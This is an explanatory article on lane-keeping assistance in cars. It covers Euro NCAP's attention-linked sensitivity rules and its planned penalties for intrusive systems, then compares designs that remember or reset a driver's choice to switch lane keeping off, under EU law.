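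2. **Start from full sensitivity.** Lane keeping works at the level that Euro NCAP's 2023 lane tests required, unless there is a reason to reduce it.
3. **Look for two signs together.** The driver must have their eyes on the road and must also do something that implies they mean to leave the lane.
4. **Hold back.** The car then either makes no correction or pushes the wheel with much less torque.
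5. **Return to full sensitivity.** This must happen immediately once the car classifies the driver as distracted or drowsy, and in under one second if it can no longer determine the driver's state.

A further rule covers short glances, which may end before the car classifies the driver as distracted. If the driver looks away from the road for up to four seconds, full sensitivity must return soon enough to prevent a lane departure. In the earlier example, the tyre of a car drifting at 0.3 m/s in a narrow country lane reaches the line after 1.5 seconds, so a system that waited for the glance to last two seconds would respond too late.

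Sensitivity stays at its full level if the car is heading for a road edge, or towards oncoming or overtaking traffic. Euro NCAP says it aims to keep lane keeping available in the situations where it matters. An attentive driver rarely wants to leave the road, but may be watching the road ahead and miss a motorcycle coming up behind. Some of Euro NCAP's overtaking tests recreate this mistake. The test car signals about a second before it starts to change lanes, while a faster vehicle approaches in the lane it is moving into. To pass the test, the car must avoid a collision even though the lane change is deliberate.

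These exclusions will sometimes frustrate a careful driver. Someone who meets a tractor on a narrow road may deliberately move onto the verge, and the car may then steer them back towards the tractor.

The rules also fall short of what Palao described, because he wants no correction at all while he is in control. Under the rules, he must both be attentive and show that he means to cross the line for the car to hold back. Gentle steering without an indicator may not count as showing this, and it is the movement that lane keeping most easily mistakes for a drift.

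Knowing where the driver is looking can still help, because the software can need less evidence that a movement is deliberate when the driver is watching the road. In the earlier false-alarm example, a driver experienced ten unwanted corrections for every useful one. If the driver was watching the road during nine of those ten, and the car recognised six of those nine movements as deliberate, four unwanted corrections would remain.

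Carmakers lose little in Euro NCAP's tests by making a system intervene less when the driver is attentive. Euro NCAP runs its single-vehicle lane tests with the driver's state unknown, so the system stays at full sensitivity throughout. It encourages carmakers to describe how the system responds to the driver's attention, and the laboratory can then choose to test the car with both an attentive and an inattentive driver.

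### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a dashed centre line. The lane is 3.5 m wide, and the driver moves over 1.2 m at 0.4 m/s. The car's tyre reaches the centre line after about two seconds and ends up nearly 40 cm beyond it.

| What happens | Sensitivity | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The driver watches the road and indicates, and no traffic is near | Reduced | No correction, or a weak one |
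| The driver watches the road but steers gently without indicating | Reduced only if the software infers an intention | Depends on the carmaker |
| The driver watches the road, but a car is approaching in the other lane | Full | A correction away from the oncoming car and towards the cyclist |
| The driver looks at a phone and drifts towards the road edge | Full | A correction away from the edge and the cyclist |
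| The driver moves out on purpose, then looks at a phone beside the cyclist | Returns to full | Possibly a correction back towards the cyclist |

The first and fourth rows show the system working as intended. It leaves the careful driver alone and helps the distracted one.

The case in the last row is harder to get right, because the car is already over the line when full sensitivity returns. A driver might also look away for a good reason, such as checking a mirror to see if they have cleared the cyclist. Euro NCAP's conditions for the link do not mention mirrors. If the software treated that glance as distraction, it could start pushing the car back while the cyclist was still alongside. None of the tests in the lane protocol includes a cyclist, so a car could earn all five points and still handle this badly.

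### Testing on public roads

Euro NCAP has also started testing driver assistance on public roads. Each car it rates will cover about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries, according to Autocar. Extra sensors inside and outside the car record the true speed limits and everything the car does in response. Palao wants to know whether lane keeping is aggressive, how accurate the speed-limit information is and whether the car ever brakes for no reason.

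According to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*, Euro NCAP picks the countries at random from nine so that carmakers cannot tune speed assistance for just one or two. Signs look different from country to country, and some motorway limits change with the weather.

A drive of this length should reveal frequent annoyances but could easily miss rare ones. At the rate in the General Motors study, 37 lane warnings per 100 miles, a car would give more than 400 over the route. But a car that braked for no reason once every 5,000 miles on average would have a 79% chance of never doing so during the test.

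For now, lane keeping's points for driver acceptance are based on test-track measurements. The road drive counts towards other parts of the rating, such as the accuracy of speed-limit information and whether the car recognises different kinds of lane marking.

### Losing points for annoying drivers

In November 2026 Euro NCAP announced that it would go further. Its director of strategic development, Matthew Avery, discussed the problem with Auto Express in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026). According to Miler, in *Euro NCAP vyhlásil válku otravným asistenčním systémům, které sám vyžadoval*, Avery said that cars would lose points for oversensitive driver monitoring or overly aggressive lane keeping. He compared switching the systems off to driving without a seat belt.

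Delacroix's *Euro NCAP modifie sa notation pour limiter les alertes sonores* (2026) also reports that the penalties are due in 2029. That date fits Euro NCAP's practice of revising its tests every three years. icar's *לא רק אתם שונאים את הצפצופים* (2026) adds that Euro NCAP plans to rate cars by how much they annoy drivers and to promote "threat-based" systems, which presumably react to an actual danger and not just to a lane marking or a speed limit sign.

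Critics replied that Euro NCAP had helped create the problem. Baut (2026), in *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?*, points out that Euro NCAP gave points for driver assistance for years. Miler argues that carmakers fitted the cheapest systems that would pass, and that nobody checked what they were like to use every day. TechRadar's *Sick of annoying car safety warning systems?* claims that Euro NCAP gave points for fitting the technology without analysing how effective it was.

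TechRadar's version is too strong for lane keeping, because Euro NCAP already had performance requirements for it in 2023. Miler's is more convincing, because a carmaker could do well in tests of whether the car stopped a drift while giving little thought to how often it corrected a driver who was not drifting. The new penalties would address that directly, although cars designed before 2029 will be on the road for many years.

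Penalties may also lead manufacturers to make a system do less, since that is the easiest way to make it less annoying. The crash tests limit this risk, because a car that steers too late loses points in them.

Australia's rating programme, ANCAP, is moving in the same direction. Its chief executive, Carla Hoorweg, told Kavermann, in *Tired of your car constantly beeping*, that it now also considers whether systems are so intrusive that drivers switch them off. But DRIVEN Car Guide's *Who's to blame for annoying safety tech* reports that ANCAP will act against an annoying system only if the annoyance has a measurable effect on collisions. That effect will be hard to show while crash records do not include whether lane keeping was on. Carmakers sit on the working groups preparing the 2029 tests, so they should know early what to expect.

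### Lane keeping adapted to the individual

Drivers disagree about how early lane keeping should act and how firmly it should steer. One approach is to copy each driver's habits, so that someone who normally drives close to the line gets later corrections.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Method to Develop the Driver-Adaptive Lane-Keeping Assistance System*, question whether drivers want lane keeping matched to their own driving. In their earlier study of 24 drivers, 15 said such a system differed significantly from what they preferred. Someone who drives close to the line may still want the car to be more cautious.

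The researchers therefore asked drivers to rate many different corrections in a simulator at 80 km/h. They found that each driver's preferred timing fitted a simple rule:

*distance from the line at which the car should act = preferred margin + preferred time × sideways speed*

For example, a driver might prefer a margin of 0.3 m and a time of 0.5 seconds. If the car drifts at 0.3 m/s, it should act 0.45 m from the line. In a 3.5 m lane, the driver could move almost 0.4 m from the centre before the car acted. In a 2.75 m country lane, a centred car has only 0.45 m on each side, so the same setting would trigger a correction as soon as the car began to drift. A preference learned on one road may therefore be wrong for another.

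Chen and colleagues then trained a model to predict these preferences from ordinary driving and tested it on 12 new drivers. On average, the drivers rated the personalised system 4.56 out of 5 and a fixed system set to the average preference 4.40. Six preferred the personalised system, three rated the two equally and three rated the personalised one slightly lower. All 12 found the personalised system acceptable, and ten found the fixed one acceptable. Most of the benefit may therefore come from choosing one good setting, and personalisation may mainly help drivers with unusual preferences.

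Kim, Park and Han (November 2026) took the opposite approach in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, building a controller that copies how a person steers through bends, within safety limits. The controller steers continuously, so it is closer to lane centring than to the brief corrections that annoy drivers.

Two people drove a simulator through 16 bends at 30 to 70 km/h. The method used these drives to estimate how far each driver liked to move towards the inside of a bend and how far ahead they aimed. At 70 km/h, the estimated aiming distance was about 21 m for one driver and 10 m for the other.

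A car that copies its driver also copies their bad habits. The researchers therefore added a penalty for any version of the controller that left less than 0.25 m between the car and the edge of the lane:

*penalty = ((0.25 − clearance) ÷ 0.25)²*

The penalty is zero when the car is 0.25 m from the line, a quarter at 0.125 m and one when the car touches the line. For the first driver, the controller without the penalty let the car come within 0.22 m of the line on two of the bends. With the penalty, the car came no closer than 0.27 and 0.28 m on those bends, and the controller followed the driver's own path almost as closely as before. In later tests with a physical steering wheel, the controller with the penalty kept the car more than 0.25 m from the line for both drivers.

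These results show that a car can imitate a driver without copying their narrowest margins. The objection from Chen and colleagues remains, because the tests measured how well the controller reproduced each person's driving, and drivers may not like a car that steers as they do.

Neither kind of personalisation solves the problem of telling whether a driver means to cross the line. Chen and colleagues' system still infers this from the force on the steering wheel, so a gentle move around a cyclist could trigger a correction, although at a distance from the line that suits the driver better.

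### When the camera is wrong, or annoying

Driver State Link makes lane keeping depend on a second system that can fail. The camera may be unable to detect the driver's eyes, so the system has to estimate attention from head position. Euro NCAP then lets the car continue to intervene less if separate software can infer the driver's intentions, but the car must notify the driver of the problem within ten seconds.

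The car is less likely to hold back wrongly if it requires signs both that the driver is attentive and that the move is deliberate. Suppose the camera wrongly classifies 10% of inattentive drivers as attentive, and the software misclassifies 5% of their drifts as deliberate moves. If these errors are independent, the car wrongly holds back on 0.5% of those drifts. But they may not be independent, because a tired driver with open eyes who makes sudden steering movements could cause both errors at once.

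Even so, a system that intervenes less when the driver is attentive could prevent more crashes overall. In the earlier worked example, lane keeping prevented 8.3 injury crashes per 100 million trips with a remembered setting and 9.4 with a reset. If drivers left a quieter system on for 95% of trips, and it wrongly failed to intervene in 0.5% of drifts, it would prevent about 9.8. The 95% is an assumption, and published data on whether Driver State Link changes how often drivers leave lane keeping on are hard to find. An increase is plausible, because use rose among American drivers between 2016 and 2023, when the systems became less annoying.

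Drivers may also want to switch off the camera. When Auto Express tested seven big-selling cars in November 2026, it concentrated on speed assistance and driver monitoring. Gibson writes in *Why's my car beeping and bonging at me?* that these systems are making owners "mad". Palao told Autocar that drivers feel patronised when a car does not distinguish between levels of distraction, and that they have legitimate reasons to look away briefly, such as to change the temperature.

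Switching driver monitoring off can make lane keeping more intrusive, because the driver's state becomes unknown and lane keeping has to return to full sensitivity in under a second. A driver who switches monitoring off to stop the distraction warnings could therefore bring back lane-keeping interventions without knowing why. Carmakers could avoid this by letting drivers mute the warnings while the camera keeps working.

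Auto24's *Радикальные изменения от ЕС* reports that all new cars in the EU have needed a distraction warning since July 2026, and that the warning switches back on at every start. If the camera that monitors the driver switches back on too, the reset also restores the car's ability to intervene less when the driver is attentive.

Sensitivity that changes during a trip gives the driver another mode to keep track of. Euro NCAP requires a message when the camera's performance is degraded, but its conditions for the link do not require the car to show whether sensitivity is full or reduced. A driver might pass a cyclist without feeling anything on Monday and get a firm push in the same place on Tuesday because sunglasses kept the camera from seeing their eyes. The push may also be stronger than usual when the driver is distracted, since Euro NCAP then permits more than its normal torque limit.

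Lane keeping that intervenes less when the driver is attentive is easier to use than a setting that silently resets. When it works properly, the driver does not need to know which state it is in, because full sensitivity returns when they look away. But a driver who almost never feels a correction cannot easily tell whether lane keeping is intervening less or switched off. This matters little in a car that turns lane keeping on at every start, but in a car that remembers the last setting, drivers are even less likely to notice that they left it off.

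## Ways to remember a driver's choice, and the arguments for and against

Some drivers will switch lane keeping off even if carmakers make it less intrusive. At the next start, the car can keep that choice or discard it. It can also keep the choice only for one person, for a limited time or for part of the system, or it can turn lane keeping back on but let the driver quickly switch it off again.

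### Memory for the car and memory for the driver

The simplest design is a fully remembered setting, in which the car stores the driver's choice and restores it at every start, as the Honda Accord does with lane keeping. If a driver switches lane keeping off, it stays off until someone changes the setting, which may be after the owner has sold the car. A buyer who has never felt lane keeping make a correction in that car has little reason to suspect that it is off.

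The seller can prevent this by clearing the memory, but has to think of doing it. Volvo's *Resetting settings in the driver profile* describes a menu that resets either the active driver's profile or all profiles, and works only while the car is stationary.

A driver profile stores one driver's settings. The car identifies the driver from a key, a phone or a choice on the screen, and loads the matching profile. If it can't identify the driver, it can load a guest profile with all assistance functions on. Volvo's cars save settings in profiles, although the functions covered may vary by model.

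Profiles fail when the car misidentifies the driver, for instance because someone has borrowed the owner's key. In the earlier count of 1,000 starts, a remembered setting left other drivers without protection they expected on 25 trips. If those drivers used the owner's key half of the time, a profile would halve that number. A rental company could hand over every car set to the guest profile. But a profile does not help an owner who switches lane keeping off for roadworks and forgets to switch it back on, because the car restores the owner's last setting at the next start.

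EU law rules out both designs for emergency lane keeping, which has to be on whenever anyone switches on the car.

### One button at every start

Renault and its sister brand Dacia store the driver's preferences but still reset the functions. Their My Safety button works like this in the Clio, according to Renault's handbook:

1. The owner selects a group of functions to switch off, using a menu on the central screen. The car stores this as "Perso" mode.
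2. At the next start, all the functions are on and the button is lit.
3. The driver presses the button, and a message on the instrument panel asks for a second press.
4. A second press straight afterwards switches off the selected functions. The light on the button goes out, and another message confirms the change.
5. One more press, at any time, switches them all back on.

The handbook adds that the alerts come back when the driver unlocks the car, opens a door or, at the latest, restarts the engine, depending on how long the engine has been off. In the Megane handbook, Renault tells owners to configure the preset only while the car is stationary.

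Reviewers like the button. In *Renault et Dacia suppriment avec un seul bouton les alertes sonores*, Aumont (2026) contrasts it with other brands' systems, where the driver usually has to search the menus and switch off each function separately. In *Modern ADAS driver-assistance systems can be borderline dangerous*, Barker writes that he switches off lane keeping before doing anything else in a car, and that he found his new favourite button in a Megane. According to Motor1, Glen Sealey, Renault's general manager in Australia, said of buttons in general that using one to reach a frequently used function is safer than fumbling through a submenu while driving.

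Dacia's chief executive, Katrin Adt, told Autocar that My Safety is the most used button in the company's cars (reported in R. B., 2026, *Dacia razkrila, kateri gumb vozniki pritiskajo najpogosteje*). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a driver who used the preset on a third of 1,000 starts would still press the button more than 600 times, probably more often than most other buttons in the car. The share of starts on which drivers use the preset would be more informative, but published figures are hard to find.

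Dacia also has a commercial interest in the subject. It wants the European Commission to pause or relax some new requirements for the smallest cars. Adt said the company had adapted to about 100 new rules, expected another 107 by 2030, and spent about a quarter of its research and development budget on complying with regulation.

### Whether a preset breaks the one-at-a-time rule

EU law lets a driver switch off automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping only one at a time, and only by a sequence of actions. A button that switches off several functions at once seems to conflict with this.

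The contents of the group probably explain why it does not. In the Clio, My Safety covers lane departure prevention, the speeding sound, road sign detection and the driver vigilance warning. In the Bigster, Dacia adds distraction, fatigue and blind-spot warnings. Neither list includes emergency braking, so the preset switches off at most one of the two systems that the rule covers. Pressing twice counts as the required sequence of actions and also complies with Euro NCAP's ban on switching off with a single momentary push.

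This reasoning depends on reading "one at a time" to mean that a driver cannot switch off both emergency systems together. Under a stricter reading, a driver also could not switch off lane keeping in the same action as a speed warning. The first reading fits the text better, because the rule mentions only the emergency systems. Renault also needs approval to sell its cars in the EU, so an approval authority has presumably accepted the design. The preset may instead switch off only the ordinary nudges and leave the emergency correction on, since the name "lane departure prevention" could cover either or both.

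Dacia's British website (2026) gives automatic emergency braking as an example of a function that a driver might disable in the city with My Safety. The example is probably a mistake. The list of functions on the same page does not include emergency braking, and in a car sold in the EU, a preset that switched off both emergency braking and emergency lane keeping would break the rule.

According to Which?, EU rules also require the drowsiness warning to be on at every start. A Renault driver can therefore undo much of the reset with two presses, but emergency braking stays on.

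### Remembering only part of the system

A car can also leave lane keeping on and remember how the driver likes it to behave. The driver chooses early or late correction, or a sound or vibration warning, and the car restores that choice at the next start. Kia does this with the volume and type of its lane warnings.

A carmaker can offer a lane-keeping setting that intervenes later, and have the car remember it, without breaking EU law or losing Euro NCAP points for how that setting performs. Euro NCAP tests an adjustable system at its middle setting, or at the next weaker one if there is no exact middle. The EU's approval test uses the setting that intervenes latest, so the correction still meets the legal minimum at a solid line even if a driver chooses that setting.

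A late setting could prevent the most common complaint. In the 2.75 m country lane described earlier, a car drifting at 0.3 m/s triggers a correction after 15 cm if the threshold is one second from the line. With a threshold of 0.2 seconds, the car can move 39 cm first, so a driver who moves over 30 cm to leave room for a van feels no correction. But a later correction starts closer to the line, so the system may have to steer harder.

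Another option is to split the system in two. Emergency lane keeping would come on at every start, while ordinary lane keeping assist would stay as the driver last left it. The owner of the Hyundai i20 could then have switched off the centre-line nudges once and kept the correction for road edges and oncoming traffic.

Euro NCAP's rules already allow for systems with one mode for the emergency function alone and another that adds lane keeping assist. In the emergency-only mode, corrections at dashed lines do not have to come back when the driver-monitoring camera stops working. Euro NCAP runs its lane tests with only "default on" systems active, so lane keeping assist that remembers the driver's setting would probably score no points in those tests. But the correction tests are for the emergency function, so a carmaker would lose few points by letting drivers keep lane keeping assist off.

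The main drawback of this design is that the driver has to understand the difference between two similar functions. Volvo's *Activating/deactivating Steering assistance* shows one way to make the difference clearer, with a single setting called "Collision avoidance assistance" that covers steering corrections for leaving the road, for oncoming vehicles and for the risk of being hit from behind. A name that describes the danger is easier to interpret than two names that both contain the word "lane".

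The split would not remove every unwanted intervention. On Tuesday's narrow road, the emergency function could still steer the car back towards the parked van if the centre line was solid or another car was approaching.

### Memory that expires

A car could also keep the driver's choice for a set time and then switch the system back on. Seat-belt rules provide a precedent. European Union law applies UN Regulation No 16, which lets carmakers give drivers a way to silence the seat-belt reminder for a short time while the car is stationary, though the visual warning always stays. The sound must come back when someone switches the car on after it has been off for more than 30 minutes.

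The 30-minute rule, if applied to lane keeping, would help the nurse who visits eight patients in a morning. If each visit took 20 minutes, she would switch lane keeping off once instead of eight times, and it would be on again the next day.

How long the setting should last depends on why the driver switched the feature off. If the driver did so for roadworks and then forgot to switch it back on, the setting should expire soon. The earlier count assumed ten such lapses of 15 trips each, or 150 unprotected trips. If the setting expired overnight and the driver made three more trips on the day of each lapse, the total would be 30.

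An owner who always wants lane keeping off would prefer a longer period. With 1,000 starts a year and a setting that lasted a month, lane keeping would switch back on 12 times a year. Even if the owner failed to notice half the time, it could surprise them on about six trips, compared with 100 under a reset at every start. Each surprise might be worse, though, because after a month without corrections the owner would no longer expect one.

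A message could help at that moment. Drivers would probably soon ignore a start-up message that appeared on every trip, but they would be more likely to notice one that appeared 12 times a year. The light on Renault's button stays visible after a message has disappeared, so a driver who misses the start-up display can still check the button at a red light.

EU law does not allow emergency lane keeping to stay off after a restart, even for 30 minutes. Carmakers can therefore offer a temporary memory of the driver's choice only for functions that the law does not require to switch back on, such as ordinary lane keeping assist with its own switch.

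| Design | Prevents unexpected steering? | Protects a second driver, hirer or later owner? | Effort | Compatible with EU law and Euro NCAP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully remembered setting | Yes, for a regular driver who remembers it | No, if the last driver left it off | One change | Not for emergency lane keeping |
| Driver profile | Yes, if the car recognises the driver | Yes, unless they use the owner's key or profile | One change per driver | Not for emergency lane keeping |
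| Preset button | Only on trips when the driver presses it | Yes, after a restart | Two presses at each start | Yes, if it does not combine the two emergency systems |
| Remembered sensitivity or warning type | Partly, because there are fewer corrections | Mostly, though help may come later than they expect | One change | Yes, if the function stays on and the latest setting passes the approval test |
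| Remembered lane keeping assist, with emergency lane keeping always returning | Mostly, except in the emergency function's situations | In those situations only | One change | Yes |
| Memory that expires | Until it expires | Only after it expires | One change per period | Not for emergency lane keeping |
| Start-up message | Only if the driver reads and remembers it | It tells them what is on, but does not change it | A glance at each start | Yes |

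### What an owner's repeated choice reveals

The argument for remembering a driver's setting starts from the idea that an informed owner's repeated choice reflects information the car lacks. Denis Le Vot, who then ran Dacia, made a strong version of this argument in Top Gear's *Dacia boss* (2022). He said that people deactivate lane keeping because they have assessed the situation, "so why would we sell it?" Dacia was leaving such equipment out at the time, and Euro NCAP had given the Jogger one star and two other Dacia models two stars. EU law has since made emergency lane keeping compulsory, so buyers of new cars can no longer choose to go without it.

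Some choices to switch a function off are clearly well informed, because the driver knows about a fault that the car cannot detect. Which?'s *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’* describes a driver whose car braked from 110 to 40 km/h on a motorway after detecting a speed limit for a side road. It advises readers to switch off the function that matches the car's speed to the detected limit when driving on roads where they have had incorrect alerts before.

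A choice also tells us more if the driver keeps making it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a simple estimate for someone who starts with no idea of what to expect and has seen the same outcome *n* times in a row:

*chance of the same outcome next time = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

If an owner has switched lane keeping off once, the estimated chance that they will want it off at the next start is 67%. After they have switched it off at 20 starts in a row, the estimate is 95%. A single press is therefore a weak reason to keep the feature off for years. A car could count the presses and wait for 20 in a row, which is a fairly good reason, before asking the parked driver whether to keep the setting.

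The best argument against remembering the setting is that a choice made in annoyance can outlast its cause. Laplace's formula assumes that nothing changes, but a software update may make lane keeping gentler, and an owner whose car keeps it off will never feel the improvement. By the twentieth start, the driver may also be pressing the button out of habit, in which case the later presses add very little evidence of what the driver prefers.

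The survey by Mohammad and colleagues found that many owners are also not well informed. CarSifu reports that Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, said "the real challenge lies in convincing consumers" that safety technology is necessary. On this view, many drivers who switch it off have misunderstood its value.

In *Bring Back Buttons*, an article for the British road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart (Campbell, 2025), Euro NCAP's president, Céline Vallaude, called complaints about systems that infuriate drivers "valid". She said that early systems often give attentive drivers unnecessary warnings. If she is right, owners of those systems often have good reasons to switch them off. Euro NCAP's new tests will not improve cars already on the road, so the argument for remembering the setting is strongest for the owners of those cars.

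Even a well-informed choice to turn off lane keeping may be bad for other people. A car that drifts over the centre line can kill someone in an oncoming car, who had no say in that choice. This is a good reason for the law to overrule some drivers' preferences. But unwanted steering can also endanger others, such as a cyclist the driver is trying to avoid. And the argument supports a reset only if the reset leads drivers to leave the feature on.

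### Drivers who always undo the reset

If a driver switches lane keeping off at every start, the reset adds work and provides no protection once the system is off. A driver who sometimes forgets may also be surprised to find it on. This part of the case for remembering the setting is hard to dispute, but it is unclear how many drivers it applies to.

Campbell writes that many drivers now routinely turn these systems off, much as they put on a seat belt, and Barker switches off lane keeping in every car. But motoring journalists move between unfamiliar cars and may be more easily irritated than an owner who has had months to get used to one car. The British surveys do not show how often people switch the systems off, so they cannot confirm or refute Campbell's claim.

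Drivers may also misjudge their own lapses. Hardly anyone expects to drift out of their lane on a particular trip, so a driver's confidence says little about whether they will need help. Someone who is tired or preoccupied may be more likely both to drift and to forget to press the button. Suppose a driver forgets on 10% of starts and is twice as likely to drift on those trips. They would then account for about 18% of the driver's drifts:

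*(0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.18*

The reset would help on the trips when the driver needed lane keeping most. But a correction would also surprise the driver on those trips, and a preoccupied driver may react badly to unexpected steering.

TechRadar argues that shortcut buttons that turn everything off make the systems' existence "almost pointless". This is fair for trips on which the driver presses the button. But the systems stay on when the driver doesn't press it, and the button spares some drivers from searching a menu for the setting while driving.

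Vehicle sharing is a stronger argument for the reset, because the owner's choice doesn't show what the next driver wants. The General Safety Regulation applies the same start-up rule to lane departure warning in buses and lorries, whose drivers may change with every shift, and the reset keeps one driver's setting from carrying over to the next. This benefit hardly exists in a car that only one person drives, and driver profiles could provide much of it in a shared car.

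### Whether annoyance spreads to other systems

The third argument for memory is that drivers lose trust in all assistance if the car keeps ignoring their choice. Annoyance may also lead drivers to take drastic measures. An Auto Express writer found the BYD Seal 6 so invasive that they covered its driver-monitoring camera and considered ripping it out. NHTSA had a similar fear in 2007 about stability control without an off button.

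However, the writer was reacting to persistent nagging, which a car can produce whatever settings it starts with. A reset makes the nagging worse by bringing back an alert the driver has already turned off, but the alert itself is the main problem. The writer called shortcut buttons progress, but thought it would be much better if drivers did not feel the need to turn the systems off at all.

Drivers in the General Motors study kept collision alerts on far more often than lane warnings, which suggests that dislike of one system need not spread to the others. Those cars remembered their settings, so the study cannot show how repeated resets affect trust.

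A shared preset can still switch off lane keeping along with a speed warning that annoys the driver. The car could reduce this risk by starting the preset empty and describing each function as the driver adds it.

Researchers could test whether overriding the driver's choice damages trust in other systems by comparing two groups of otherwise identical cars, one that resets lane keeping at every start and one that keeps the driver's setting. If it does, drivers in the first group should switch off emergency braking more often.

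### User control, seat belts and stability control

Designers of computer interfaces have long argued that the user should be in control. Jakob Nielsen's usability principles include "user control and freedom", meaning that people need an easy way out of a state they did not want. Ben Shneiderman, another interface researcher, advises designers to let users initiate actions rather than merely respond to the system.

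A car with an accessible off button satisfies Nielsen's principle even if the setting resets, because the driver can still turn the system off. Shneiderman's is harder to satisfy, because a reset makes the driver respond to the car at every start. But both principles come mainly from software, where a mistake usually affects only the user and can often be undone. A head-on crash can injure other people and cannot be undone. The principles are a good reason to make the off button easy to reach, but they are not enough to decide whether the car should remember the driver's choice.

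Supporters of the reset can point to seat-belt reminders, which also return on every trip. Few people think a car should remember that its owner prefers to drive without a belt. The comparison works as far as habit is concerned, because a repeated preference can be a bad one. It fails in other ways:

- A driver can end the reminder by fastening the belt, which takes a few seconds and is almost always the right thing to do. No single action satisfies lane keeping for the whole trip, and staying in the middle of the lane is sometimes wrong.
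- A reminder makes a noise but does not move the car.
- The belt mainly protects the person wearing it, while lane keeping also protects people in other cars. On this point, the case for overruling the driver is stronger for lane keeping than for belts.

A rule that many drivers resent may not last, even when the behaviour it enforces is sensible. American cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and later in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it.

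Stability control resembles lane keeping more closely, because it acts on the car itself and the law requires it to switch back on at every start. But drivers usually switch stability control off for a particular place, while many dislike lane keeping on roads they use every day, so the comparison fails. NHTSA's exceptions for some four-wheel-drive settings may be a better parallel, since they let the car keep the driver's choice after a restart.

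### The review due by July 2027

The European Commission can take up this disagreement in a report that the General Safety Regulation requires by 7 July 2027. The report must cover how well the regulation's safety systems have worked, including their "convenience for the user". The Commission must also evaluate the error rate of speed assistance in real driving, and it can propose changes to the law.

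Dacia wants lighter requirements for small cars, while the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants the law to go further. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) argues that voluntary ratings cannot replace legislation, and asks the Commission to base the next revision on Euro NCAP's 2026 tests. It considers accurate speed-limit information essential for drivers to accept speed assistance, but takes no position on remembered settings.

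The report must also cover the systems' "penetration rates". If the Commission takes this to mean the share of cars that have each system, the figure will be of little use in judging the reset, since new cars must have the systems anyway. The Commission would need to know the share of trips on which drivers leave each system on, and how soon after starting the car they switch it off on the rest.
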